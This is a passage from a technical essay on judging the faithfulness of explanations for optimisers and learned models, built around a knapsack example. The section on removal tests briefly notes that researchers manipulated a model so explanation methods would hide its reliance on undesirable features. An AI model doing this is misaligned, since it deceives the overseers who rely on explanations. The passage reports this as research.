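The first premise is true, but the second does not follow from it, because the same function can have a much shorter description. Plain branch and bound explored more than a billion nodes for the 31 identical 2 kg items, yet "halve the limit and round down" gives the right number to pack at every limit up to 62 kg. Rudin could fairly answer that this rule should replace the solver. But the rule works only for identical items, so a company that packs different items still needs the solver.

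Explaining one decision also requires only part of the function. "With A in the bag there is no room for B or C, and together they are worth more" is true and complete for the 10 kg bag, and isn't meant to cover any other bag. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly replies to Rudin that explanations of single cases can complement an understanding of the whole model.

The third premise holds when an explanation comes with only an average score. Someone who knows only that the value-per-kilogram rule is right 94% of the time cannot know that it fails at 10 kg. But sometimes an analyst can calculate the range of conditions under which a claim holds. For example, B and C remain the best load for the 10 kg bag as long as A is worth no more than 14 and nothing else changes. Optimisation problems often allow this kind of calculation because people wrote the objective and the constraints.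 With a large neural network, the usual option is to test a sample of cases and hope that it is representative.

Rudin's remedy also needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that must be tested like any other. For example, researchers had treated attention, the weights a language model gives to different words, as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

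Some philosophers argue that simplified explanations can still have value even though they are wrong somewhere. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules, but a student who learns it still understands something about gases. The same defence may apply to LIME, a popular method that makes slightly altered copies of one case, runs the system on them and fits a weighted sum to the results. Even if the system computes nothing like a weighted sum, the sum can show which features make a difference in cases close to the original and which can be ignored.

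It is hard to tell a useful idealisation from a harmful one. *SIDEs* (2024) describes a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the simplification was later dropped. The ideal gas law is also false, so falsehood alone doesn't make an idealisation harmful. One difference is that people know roughly when the gas law stops being accurate, whereas the nitrogen simplification distorted the comparison between roads and farms that people wanted from the model.

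By that standard, pretending that items can be cut is a good idealisation, because any error in its answer is an overestimate and the user knows how to interpret it.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, call simplified models a "do it yourself kit" for explanations. They say trained professionals can use such a model to work out what the system would do in other cases and where it might fail, but that giving someone the model itself as an explanation is harder than necessary.

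### Comparing outputs

If an explanation is itself a model that makes predictions, the obvious test is how often it agrees with the system. For a system f and an explanation g:

Fidelity = (number of test cases where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of test cases)

This measures faithfulness to behaviour. The value-per-kilogram rule scores 16/17, but that average does not show where the errors are, which is the measure's main fault.

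Many explanations do not predict anything by themselves. A list of important features needs a decoder, some procedure that turns the list back into an output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write the general form as

Unfaithfulness = average over x of d(f(x), s(E(x)))

where E(x) is the explanation, s is the decoder and d is the distance between two outputs. A powerful decoder can hide how little the explanation does. If someone "explains" the packing decision by listing the weights, the values and the limit, and the decoder is an optimiser, the score is perfect. The reader still has to do the whole search.

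Kumar and Ahuja found this problem in tests of explanations for image classifiers. The explanations describe an image in terms of concepts, such as a tyre or a window, and give each concept an importance. They took the final layer of a classifier, whose weights are a perfect explanation of that layer, and replaced the weights with random numbers. One older test used a decoder with about a million trained parameters. It matched the classifier's top answer 9% of the time with the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time with a completely random one, although its error on the raw scores for all classes grew from about 2 to 168. Another test still gave 100% when only the importances were random, because its decoder never used them.

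Kumar and Ahuja's own test, SURF, decodes with a simple weighted sum and compares the outputs for every class. Its errors grew with randomisation, as they should. This check somewhat favours SURF, because the final layer is also a weighted sum and SURF is bound to give it a perfect score. Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven explanation methods and judged none faithful. The best method on object recognition matched the classifier's top answer for 99.2% of images but put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Whether that counts as faithful depends on whether the user asked for the classifier's top answer or its confidence.

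### Removing the important parts

Another family of tests removes the parts of the input that an explanation picks out. Let s(x) be the system's score for its answer, and R the set of parts that the explanation names as important. Then

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the parts of the input it marks as important should greatly reduce the model's confidence in its prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because keeping only those parts should reduce that confidence very little.

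For the packing problem, the score can be the value of the best load that the available items allow. If the explanation names B and C, removing them leaves A, worth 10, so comprehensiveness is 14 − 10 = 4. B and C alone still give 14, so sufficiency is 0. Both are good results. Adding a fourth item, D, identical to B, leaves the best value at 14. Removing any single item then doesn't change that value, because at least two of B, C and D remain. A test that deletes one item at a time would therefore give every item an importance of zero.

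These tests measure behaviour, but on altered inputs that may be unlike anything the system normally handles. For example, covering a dog in a photograph with a grey square doesn't produce an ordinary photograph without a dog. Kumar and Ahuja note that a complicated model can respond unpredictably to such inputs, and that there is no agreed way to delete a feature completely without disturbing others. Earlier researchers exploited this weakness by changing how a model behaved on the unnatural inputs that explanation methods use, which hid its reliance on undesirable features when it handled real inputs.

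An exact optimiser does not rely on training data, so it solves an altered problem as reliably as the original. But the alteration may not be relevant to the question someone needs answered. For example, removing the weight limit lets all three items go in the bag, which confirms that the limit matters but does not help someone choose between a 10 kg and an 11 kg bag.

A test can also resemble the explanation method too closely. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) criticises tests for this when they alter inputs much as LIME does. A good score may then show only that the test and the method work alike.

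### Predicting the system

If an explanation is faithful and people can use it, it should help them predict what the system will do next. This is simulatability:

Simulatability = (share of correct predictions with the explanation) − (share without it)

It measures faithfulness to behaviour, mixed with how well the observer understands the explanation. Some studies leave out the subtraction.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) used a test of this kind on FAX, a system in which a language model explains the decisions of another AI system. FAX drafts an explanation, splits it into claims, tests the doubtful ones by editing the situation and running the other system again, and removes or rewrites those that fail. The researchers scored each explanation by having a language model derive five predictions from it about what the other system would do in edited situations,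 then running that system to see which came true. Over 41 scenarios from a computer game, FAX scored 0.46, against 0.20 for the best rival. A version of FAX that reviewed its draft without testing the claims scored 0.18, so rewriting alone did not help.

The predictions came from each explanation's own claims, so an explanation with a few simple claims may get an easier test, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. "A 16 kg bag takes everything" would pass every test derived from it but would not help with the 10 kg bag. FAX checks claims by editing situations and running the system, and the benchmark scores them the same way, so part of FAX's lead may come from that similarity. The study had no human participants and did not give the other versions the same number of extra runs.

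An explanation can also seem faithful because it draws on prior knowledge. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on three standard datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5. A language model with no access to explanation tools scored 0.74, higher than FAX at 0.70. It presumably used general knowledge, such as the link between high glucose and diabetes, which the classifier had also learned. When the researchers removed each classifier's most important input and retrained it, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the paper's table, or 0.68 according to its text, while FAX scored 0.71.

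### Planting a known reason

The most direct test is to build a system whose reasons the researchers already know and check whether the explanation matches them. Kim and colleagues trained one game-playing agent to look for diamonds, another to hoard items and a third to avoid attacking monsters. Two of these agents could make the same move in the same situation for different reasons, and a good explanation should show the difference. This method comes closer than the other tests to checking how the system reached its decision.

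Planted reasons can also show whether the tests themselves work. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines the diagnosticity of a test F as

Diagnosticity = P(F prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

A test that guessed at random would score 50%. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this kind of testing to written explanations by editing language models so that the experimenters know which explanation is faithful. If a model uses the fact that Rihanna is a singer to answer that she is not a researcher, an explanation that cites her album sales is unfaithful, even if the sales figure is right.

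Tests that rely on planting a known reason in an AI system have two weaknesses. An agent rewarded for diamonds may have learned a shortcut that its trainers did not intend, and real systems may have more tangled reasons than any that researchers would plant. Small optimisation problems avoid some of this because a computer can list every solution and check an explanation against the list. It can also check whether the solutions that a simplified explanation predicts meet the constraints.

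### Repeating the explanation

Methods such as LIME rely on random samples, so a second run on the same decision can give a different explanation. One way to measure stability is to take the k most important features from each of two runs and compute

Overlap = (number of features on both lists) / k

If one run names B and C and the next names A and C, the overlap is 1/2. A low overlap suggests that the explanation depends on which sample was drawn, but a high overlap is not evidence of either kind of faithfulness, because a false explanation can be the same in every run. Some variation is also legitimate. In an 11 kg bag, A with B and A with C are equally good, so an explanation that names B and another that names C can both be right.

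### Do the tests agree?

Tests of faithfulness often disagree, and Shanklin and colleagues built a small example to show how badly. A system with four inputs gives a score of 20, and removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations each assign an importance to every input. Infidelity, one of the three tests, is the average squared difference between these importances and the drops in score. The other two tests use only the two inputs that the explanation ranks highest.

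| Importance of the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does better on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input, but its top two inputs on their own give a score of only 1 out of 20.

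That example was designed to produce disagreement, but tests also disagree on real data. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026), two tests of written explanations gave opposite verdicts on an average of 48% of common-sense questions, ranging from 36% to 54% across four language models. Two coin tosses would differ half the time, but the disagreement expected by chance here depends on how often each test passes an explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that conclusions about faithfulness can change with the task and the model, and calls validation an open problem.

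Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of this disagreement arises because the tests check different claims, not because of measurement error. Comprehensiveness tests whether the answer depends on the inputs an explanation identifies, while sufficiency tests whether those inputs are enough for the answer, so an explanation can pass one test and fail the other. They conclude that people should choose a test that suits how the explanation will be used, and defend that choice. This works well for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but it cannot fix a test that scores random explanations higher than perfect ones, and it does not show which of the two tests of written explanations to believe.

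The intended use may not settle the choice either. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing credit refusal notices. Both the purpose of the notices and an example in the official guidance support comparing a rejected applicant with one who only just qualified. But the rules do not specify how to treat factors that act together, such as the short credit history and the heavy credit use. A lender can therefore divide the effect between the two factors, send a notice that mentions neither, and call the notice faithful.

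## Can scores show which constraints decided?

Most commercial packages for linear programs print a sensitivity analysis with the solution, usually giving a shadow price for each constraint and the range over which that price holds, according to *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*. A manager who sees a high price beside one constraint and a zero beside another may well conclude that the first decided the plan. Analysts can also score a constraint, or an item, by removing it and solving the problem again. Either kind of score can be exactly right for one question but misleading for another that sounds almost the same.

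### Shadow prices

*pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) uses a factory example to introduce a software library for questioning optimised decisions. The factory makes chairs that earn 40 each and tables that earn 30 each. A chair takes 2 units of labour and 1 of material, and a table takes 1 of labour and 2 of material. The factory has 100 units of labour and 80 of material. The best plan is 40 chairs and 20 tables, which earns 2,200 and uses up both resources. The shadow prices are 16.67 for labour and 6.67 for material.

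Solving the problem again with 20 fewer units of material confirms the price, since profit falls by 133.33, or 20 times 6.67. But the price holds only while the factory has between 50 and 200 units of material. If the factory lost 40 units, the price would predict profit to fall by 267, but it would actually fall by 600, because below 50 units the factory makes no tables and each further unit lost means one fewer chair.

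A shadow price measures what a little more of whatever the constraint limits would be worth. People often misread it as a measure of how much the constraint shaped the plan. *OptiChat* (2025) describes a language-model assistant that answers practitioners' questions about their optimisation models. It uses shadow prices for questions about small changes, with the same warning that they apply only near the original data.

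The packing problem has a 10 kg bag, item A (6 kg, worth 10) and items B and C (5 kg, worth 7 each). If the packer could cut items up, the shadow price would be 1.4 per kilogram, the same figure used to prove the 15.6 bound. At that price, only A is worth more than the capacity it uses. The best load of whole items leaves A out, so a reader who relied on the shadow price would wrongly conclude that A belongs in the bag.

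The price also misstates the effect of changing the weight limit. When items can't be split, one more kilogram makes room for A alongside B and raises the value from 14 to 17, a gain of 3. One kilogram less lowers the value from 14 to 10, a loss of 4. Raising the limit from 6 kg to 16 kg one kilogram at a time gives gains of 0, 0, 0, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 7, which average exactly 1.4, although no single gain equals 1.4.

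Strictly speaking, the whole-item problem has no shadow price, because a shadow price is a rate for small changes. A tenth of a kilogram more adds nothing, and a tenth less lowers the total value by 4. Fellahi requested the shadow price of an integer problem from six optimisation tools. Five returned nothing or an error message. The sixth, the open-source solver HiGHS, returned 0.0, which a user could easily take to mean that the constraint doesn't matter. Fellahi's library does not return a shadow price for the integer problem, but will return the one from the version that allows fractions if the user requests it.

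A constraint in a linear program can have more than one valid price. If the packer can cut items and the bag holds exactly 6 kg, A fills it. Another kilogram of capacity would then increase the total value by 1.4 and losing one would reduce it by 1.67, so a solver can correctly report either number or anything between them. Fellahi ran three solvers on AFIRO, a standard test problem with 27 constraints. All three found the same optimal value, but HiGHS and Gurobi gave one of the constraints a price of −2.27 and CPLEX gave it 0. An explanation that quoted this price would depend on which solver the company used. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!* (1997) already warned about the output of standard software. Reporting separate rates for loosening and tightening a constraint would remove the ambiguity, but it would double the number of figures.

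### Removing one thing at a time

A leave-one-out score is the change in the best value when an analyst removes one thing and solves the problem again. Without A, the best load is still worth 14, so A scores 0. Without B, the best load is A on its own, worth 10, so B scores 4, and so does C. Each score is exactly what the packer would lose if that item were missing. But the scores add up to 8, not 14, so they don't divide the value of the load among the items.

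A affects B's score even though its own score is 0. B scores only 4 because A can substitute for it. If A were unavailable, B would score 7.

Removal works for constraints too, and it avoids the trouble with shadow prices in integer problems. In another of Fellahi's examples, a planner assigns five tasks to three production lines at the lowest total cost. Each line has a limited capacity, and the best plan costs 43. The table's last column includes Fellahi's result for line A and new calculations from the same data for lines B and C.

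| Line | Capacity used | Saving per extra unit, if tasks could be split | Actual saving if the limit is removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 of 6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 |

Lines B and C are full, but removing either line's limit saves nothing. Line A's limit raises the cost, even though half its capacity is idle. Two of the tasks would be cheapest on line A, but together they need 7 units, so one goes to line B at an extra cost of 2. One more unit of capacity on line A would bring the cost down to 41. The shadow price points to the right line here, but it values that unit at 0.5 instead of 2.

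The limit on line C still matters. Fellahi found that if line C had one unit less, no plan could meet all the limits. A removal score misses this because it measures only the effect of loosening a constraint, and loosening this one brings no benefit.

### Shapley values

Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. Let v(S) be the gain that a group S could achieve alone, and let n be the number of players. The score of player i is

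φ(i) = sum, over every group S without i, of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is a weight that depends on the size of S, and the second is what i adds by joining S. As *TopoSHAP* (2026) sets out, this is the only formula that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total gain, players who always contribute equally get equal scores, a player who never adds anything gets 0, and when two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games.

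*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an equivalent method. The players join one at a time, and each player's score is the average amount it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order. In the packing problem, the players are the items, and v(S) is the value of the best load you can pack from the items in S.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
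| A, B, C | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.83 | 4.83 |

The scores are calculated correctly and add up to 14, yet A gets 31% of the credit for a load that does not contain it. This happens because A adds a lot whenever it arrives early, and the formula gives every order the same weight. If three people each owned one item and had to share the 14, A's owner could reasonably claim a share, because A gives the others an alternative to working together. But a reader who sees "A: 31%" in an explanation of the load will probably think that A supplied 31% of its value.

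The scores can also rank the items wrongly. If A were worth 12, the best load would still be B and C, worth 14 together, but A would have the highest score, at 5.67 compared with 4.17 for each of the others.

The scores depend heavily on the choice of v. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, reports that this choice substantially affects Shapley scores for machine-learning models. In the packing problem, suppose v(S) is 1 if S contains both items in the load, B and C, and 0 otherwise. Then A scores 0, and B and C score 1/2 each. These scores show only which items the load needed, which is already clear from the load itself.

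Calculating Shapley values exactly also takes a lot of computation, because it requires v for every possible group of constraints. Scoring 30 constraints would mean solving about a billion versions of the problem, each of which may be a hard integer problem.

### Shapley scores for constraints

An analyst scores constraints by treating each one as a player that may or may not apply. The bag has two constraints, the weight limit and the rule that items must stay whole. With neither, or with only the whole-item rule, all three items go in and are worth 24. With only the weight limit, the best load is worth 15.6. With both, it is worth 14, so the two constraints together reduce the best load's value by 10.

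If the weight limit is added first, it lowers the optimal value by 8.4, and the whole-item rule then lowers it by another 1.6. If the rule is added first, it has no effect, and the limit then lowers the value by 10. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley scores of 9.2 for the limit and 0.8 for the rule, which looks like strong evidence that the weight limit decided almost everything.

The shares change if the question is why A was left out. A goes in if the packer can either ignore the weight limit or cut items up. It stays out only when both constraints apply, so each gets half the credit for excluding it. The same method, applied to the same problem, therefore gives the whole-item rule 8% of the lost value but 50% of the decision about A. Which constraint decided depends on whether the question is about the solution's value or some feature of the solution.

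Yuta Tsuchiya and Masaki Hamamoto of Hitachi have worked on scores of this kind for schedules. Their framework for measuring the contributions of constraints and parameters with Shapley values is in the list of accepted papers for ICAPS's explainable planning workshop, *HAXP* (2023). In the follow-up, *Accelerated Branch and Bound Method for Explainable Optimization-Based Scheduling*, Tsuchiya and Hamamoto (2024) say that optimised schedules often contain something a person would not have chosen. Their method estimates how much each constraint or variable contributes to that surprising feature, which is closer to what a planner wants to know than a share of the total cost. To save time, it reuses earlier solutions and checks only whether some optimal schedule has the feature, without working out the whole schedule. This reduced the calculation time in experiments on a staff assignment problem,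 which is useful but doesn't show that planners draw the right conclusions from the scores.

In *Preference Explanation and Decision Support for Multi-Objective Real-World Test Laboratory Scheduling*, Mischek and Musliu use Shapley values to help a laboratory planner set weights for several conflicting objectives, which is usually done by trial and error. They estimate how each objective affects the results on the others, then turn the estimates into suggestions for changing the weights. Following the suggestions helped to improve the objectives that the planner cared about. The planner can easily check a suggestion by running the scheduler with the new weights.

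Fellahi's library does not calculate Shapley values, which are listed as future work. To answer questions about constraints, it currently changes them and solves the problem again.

### Scores for learned systems

Machine-learning researchers use Shapley values far more than optimisation researchers do, mainly through a family of methods called SHAP. In SHAP, the players are a model's inputs, such as an applicant's income and age. A model usually can't run with an input missing, so when SHAP leaves out the applicant's income, it substitutes other people's incomes and averages the results. The score therefore depends partly on the model's output for people quite unlike the applicant.

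Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) showed how serious this problem can be in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They studied methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, have both properties.

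If a model's only input is income, completeness requires the income score to equal the applicant's result minus the average result. An applicant who gets 0.6 when the average is 0.5 therefore has an income score of +0.1, whether a slightly higher income would raise the result, lower it or not change it. The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any score and any pattern of results near the applicant's income, a sufficiently flexible type of model, such as an ordinary neural network, can produce both. So using the score alone to judge whether a higher income would help is not guaranteed to beat random guessing.

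People do use the scores for such questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on the measure of patient survival. This doesn't follow, because a Shapley value is an average in which positive and negative effects can cancel out.

The theorem covers all sufficiently flexible models, including ones nobody would train, so the scores may be more reliable for models used in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the results with predictions based on the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did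 much better than guessing on images.

Their remedy is to change the input and rerun the model as many times as the question requires. Fellahi's library does the same with constraints. This approach works well when the user has a definite question, but someone who doesn't yet know what to ask may still want a score for every input as a starting point.

Another objection to Shapley scores is that they can rank an irrelevant input above a relevant one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found this for some classifiers when they compared Shapley scores with logic-based explanations in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the model's answer. The same problem occurs in the packing example when A is worth 12. If B and C are available, the best value is 14 with or without A, so A is irrelevant in this sense but still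 gets the highest score.

Huang and Marques-Silva argue that nobody should trust Shapley values for explanation if the order of the scores can be shown to be inadequate. This goes too far, since the same scores may be a reasonable way to divide a gain, but it is a fair warning against reading them as a list of what mattered. The problem also comes more from the choice of v than from Shapley's formula. *The Explanation Game* (2025), from the same line of research, keeps the formula and changes v. When v is defined by which items are enough to make the load, A's score falls to 0.

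Changing v does not help when several answers are equally good. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no method can produce a ranking of all of them that is both faithful and stable. Equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, so one ranking cannot be right for all of these models. The 11 kg bag has the same problem because it has two equally good loads. A faithful ranking puts whichever of B and C the program packed above the other, so a ranking that always orders them the same way must be wrong about one of the loads. Allowing ties avoids this, but many explanation tools print a strict list of the "top five factors".

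### Heat maps of game-playing agents

Researchers often use saliency maps, which are heat maps of the screen, to explain programs that learn to play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 11 papers and found 46 claims, based on these maps, about how a program plays. One was that the program had recognised the start of a new race from the colour of the background. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the program's behaviour, and only three of the 46 came with any further experiment.

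Atrey and colleagues then tested three such interpretations, using versions of the games in which they could move objects. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the map lights up around it, so observers had said that the agent learns to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should light up around the tunnel wherever it is. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the colour around the tunnel became stronger or weaker depending on the direction, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent may still aim at a tunnel in the usual place, but the map is not evidence that it aims at tunnels elsewhere.

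The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The map often highlighted the score display, which suggested that the agent used its score to keep track of where to go next. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few moves or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the points the agent earned by different amounts, so the display did affect its play. But the maps hardly changed, and their changes correlated only weakly with changes in the agent's results, so a viewer could not have used them to tell a harmless change from one that got the agent killed.

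The last explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because they seemed to light up on the map as they approached. Over 1,000 frames of play, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its colour on the map. Moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference either. Human observers had apparently seen a pattern that made sense to them but wasn't there.

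These experiments cover two games and one method of training agents, so they cannot show how many of the published claims are false. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the game.

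## Can an answer to "why not the other option?" be trusted?

People who question a decision usually have another option in mind. Someone who sees B and C in the 10 kg bag may ask, "Why not A?" (A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, while B and C each weigh 5 kg and are worth 7.) The quickest way to answer is to force A in and solve the problem again. The best load with A is worth 10, which is 4 less than B and C together.

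Researchers in automated planning call such questions contrastive and answer them in much the same way. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes a method that turns the question into an extra condition, finds a plan that meets it and lets the user compare the two plans. The user can then ask a follow-up question, such as "Why not A and B together?" (No load meets that condition, because A and B weigh 11 kg.)

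Solving again can also reveal a mistake. If the tree search that stopped after 5,000 trials had packed A and a user asked "Why not leave A out?", a second search without A would probably find B and C, worth 4 more. If an approximate search finds nothing better, that proves less than it would for an exact search, as with Boston's school timetables.

### Correcting the user's picture of the problem

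A comparison of values won't satisfy a user who wrongly thinks the bag holds 11 kg. The planning survey by Chakraborti and colleagues covers a remedy called model reconciliation. The system looks for the fewest true corrections to the user's understanding of the task that would make its plan the best one under that corrected understanding too.

Suppose the user thinks that the limit is 11 kg and that A is worth 12. Correcting the limit is enough to make the user expect B and C, because together they are worth 14 and A can no longer share the bag with either. But the user still has the wrong value for A. If B's value later falls to 4, B and C are worth 11 together and remain the best load, but the user will expect A.

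A true correction can even mislead the user. Someone who believes that the limit is 11 kg and that A weighs 7 kg will correctly expect B and C, because the two errors cancel out. Telling them only that A weighs 6 kg makes them expect A and B instead. So the method depends on knowing what the user believes, and in practice somebody has to ask or guess.

### Conditions that clash

A user who understands the problem may still want to know what stands in A's way. One answer is a conflict set, a set of conditions that no solution can meet together, although dropping any one of them makes a solution possible. For "Why not A?", the conflict set is:

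1. A is in the bag.
2. The load is worth at least 14.
3. The load weighs at most 10 kg.
4. Items stay whole.

If the first condition were dropped, B and C would satisfy the others. Dropping the second would allow A alone, and dropping the third would allow all three items. Without the fourth, A and 0.8 of B would be allowed, with a value of 15.6.

A solver can find such a set by deleting conditions one at a time. If the remaining conditions still clash, the deleted one was unnecessary and stays out. Otherwise the solver puts it back.

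The second condition makes the answer more informative. If the conditions don't clash, the user's option is as good as the chosen one. If they clash even without the second condition, the option is impossible. If they clash only when it is included, the option is possible but worse. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, interpret a conflict set that includes the second condition in the same way.

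That last inference isn't safe, because a problem can have several conflict sets. Suppose the courier also bans A because it is fragile. "A is in the bag" and "A is banned" then form another conflict set, but a solver may still report the original four conditions. A user who hears only about the weight may buy a stronger bag, and A will still be left out because of the ban. Every condition the solver reported was true and necessary to that conflict, but removing one did not solve the user's problem.

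A short conflict set can also require a long proof. For the earlier bag of 31 identical items, only three conditions conflict (a value of at least 31, a weight of at most 31 kg, and whole items only), but plain branch and bound needs over a billion nodes to confirm that they can't all be met.

### Turning the conflict into a graph or a text

Conflict sets for real schedules can contain dozens of conditions. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* introduced X-MILP, a method that arranges them in a "graph of reasons". Each point in the graph is a condition, which the program puts into words using a template, as in "activity 3 must finish before activity 7 starts". A line joins two conditions if they involve the same choice. The graph is always connected, because if it split into separate pieces, one piece would contain a clash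 by itself and the rest would be unnecessary.

In one example, a project with 30 activities takes at least 43 units of time, and the user asks why activity 24 doesn't finish before time 41. X-MILP adds the user's condition, requires the project to finish by time 43 and looks for a conflict set.

The tests covered 1,440 scheduling problems and 240 auctions. For the schedules, the median time was 3.3 seconds to find a conflict set and 31.2 seconds to solve the original problem. But in one group of medium-sized auctions, finding an explanation took 550 seconds on average, about 20 times as long as finding the solution. The commercial solver CPLEX, which doesn't guarantee the smallest conflict set, matched the size of the smallest one in about 70% of cases. A method that guarantees the smallest set took about 40,000 times as long on average. The tests measured only time and size, so they don't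 show whether people understand the graphs.

In October 2026, Lera-Leri and colleagues added a language model, GPT-4o, to turn the graph into a paragraph. They tested it on project schedules and on degree plans, which list university subjects for a student who wants a particular job. One student's plan has Programming Fundamentals in semester 2. If the student asks why it isn't in semester 3, the correct answer is that semester 3 would be just as good, which the search confirms by finding no conflict set. GPT-4o, working from the plan and the data without that search, generated a false explanation that semester 3 would clash with the prerequisites of other subjects. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it shows that the model's answer may rely on a false assumption in the question.

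The main comparison used 130 questions that had conflict sets. GPT-4o received either the graph or the same conditions as a plain list. For degree plans, GPT-4o's text included 84% of the reasons with the graph and 64% with the list. For project schedules, the figures were 85% and 69%. The graph made little difference when there were fewer than five reasons.

An explanation that gives only 84% of the reasons doesn't rule out the user's option, however, because every condition in a conflict set is necessary. Even a text that mentions every listed reason can have a gap. When the student asked why Programming Fundamentals wasn't in semester 4, GPT-4o correctly explained that two later subjects depend on it and that the university offers them only in certain seasons. But it didn't mention that the degree ends after six semesters, and without that limit semester 4 would not be too late. The limit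 wasn't in the conflict set because it is built into the model of the problem, which has no seventh semester. For the same reason, X-MILP would not list "items stay whole" as a reason for leaving out A.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also measured readability with a formula that estimates how many years of education a reader needs. The degree-plan explanations scored about 21 years, which is high for people choosing courses for a first degree.

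OptiChat, the assistant for practitioners, divides the work in a similar way. A language model interprets the question and words the answer, while a solver does the calculation. This guards against invented arithmetic, but the language model can still misunderstand the question. If the assistant tests "Why not A and B?" when the user asked "Why not A?", it will correctly find that the combination is impossible, and the user will wrongly conclude that A can't go in the bag.

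### Changes that would let A in

Another way to answer "Why not A?" is to give a counterfactual explanation, which here is a change to the problem that would have made A part of the solution. The packing problem has many such explanations, depending on which number is allowed to change.

| Number that may change | Change that lets A in | Best load afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of A | From 6 kg to 5 kg | A with B or C, worth 17 |
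| Value of A | From 10 to 14 | A, or B and C, worth 14 |
| Weight limit, upwards | From 10 kg to 11 kg | A with B or C, worth 17 |
| Weight limit, downwards | From 10 kg to anything from 6 kg to just under 10 kg | A, worth 10 |
| Weight of B, upwards | From 5 kg to anything more | A, worth 10 |
| Value of B | From 7 to 3 | A, or B and C, worth 10 |

All of these are true. If any number may change, the smallest change that would make A the best load is a tiny reduction in the weight limit or a tiny increase in the weight of B or C. B and C fill the bag exactly, so they would no longer fit together if it held a gram less. This shows the user that the decision was close on weight, but it doesn't help someone who wants to get A into a good load.

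The same thing happens in an example from *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026), where a program has to choose from ten items the cheapest set that weighs at least 2,358. The best set weighs 2,401. For four of the seven items left out, the smallest change that brings the item in reduces the weights of the chosen items by a total of 44, which leaves the original set at 2,357, one unit short. All four explanations therefore work by making the original set too light, and none changes the item the user asked about.

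Restricting the changes can make the answer more useful. *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024) gives the example of the World Food Programme, which uses optimisation to choose food for its aid baskets. A supplier whose product is rejected can change its price and perhaps its nutritional content, so the search should cover only those numbers. Likewise, the owner of A needs to hear about its weight and value, while the owner of the bag may care about the limit.

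Somebody also has to decide how to measure the size of a change. If the size is just the sum of the numerical changes, the units determine whether taking 1 kg off A is a smaller change than adding 4 to its value. The weight change is smaller in kilograms (1 against 4) but larger in grams (1,000 against 4).

### Weak, strong and relative counterfactuals

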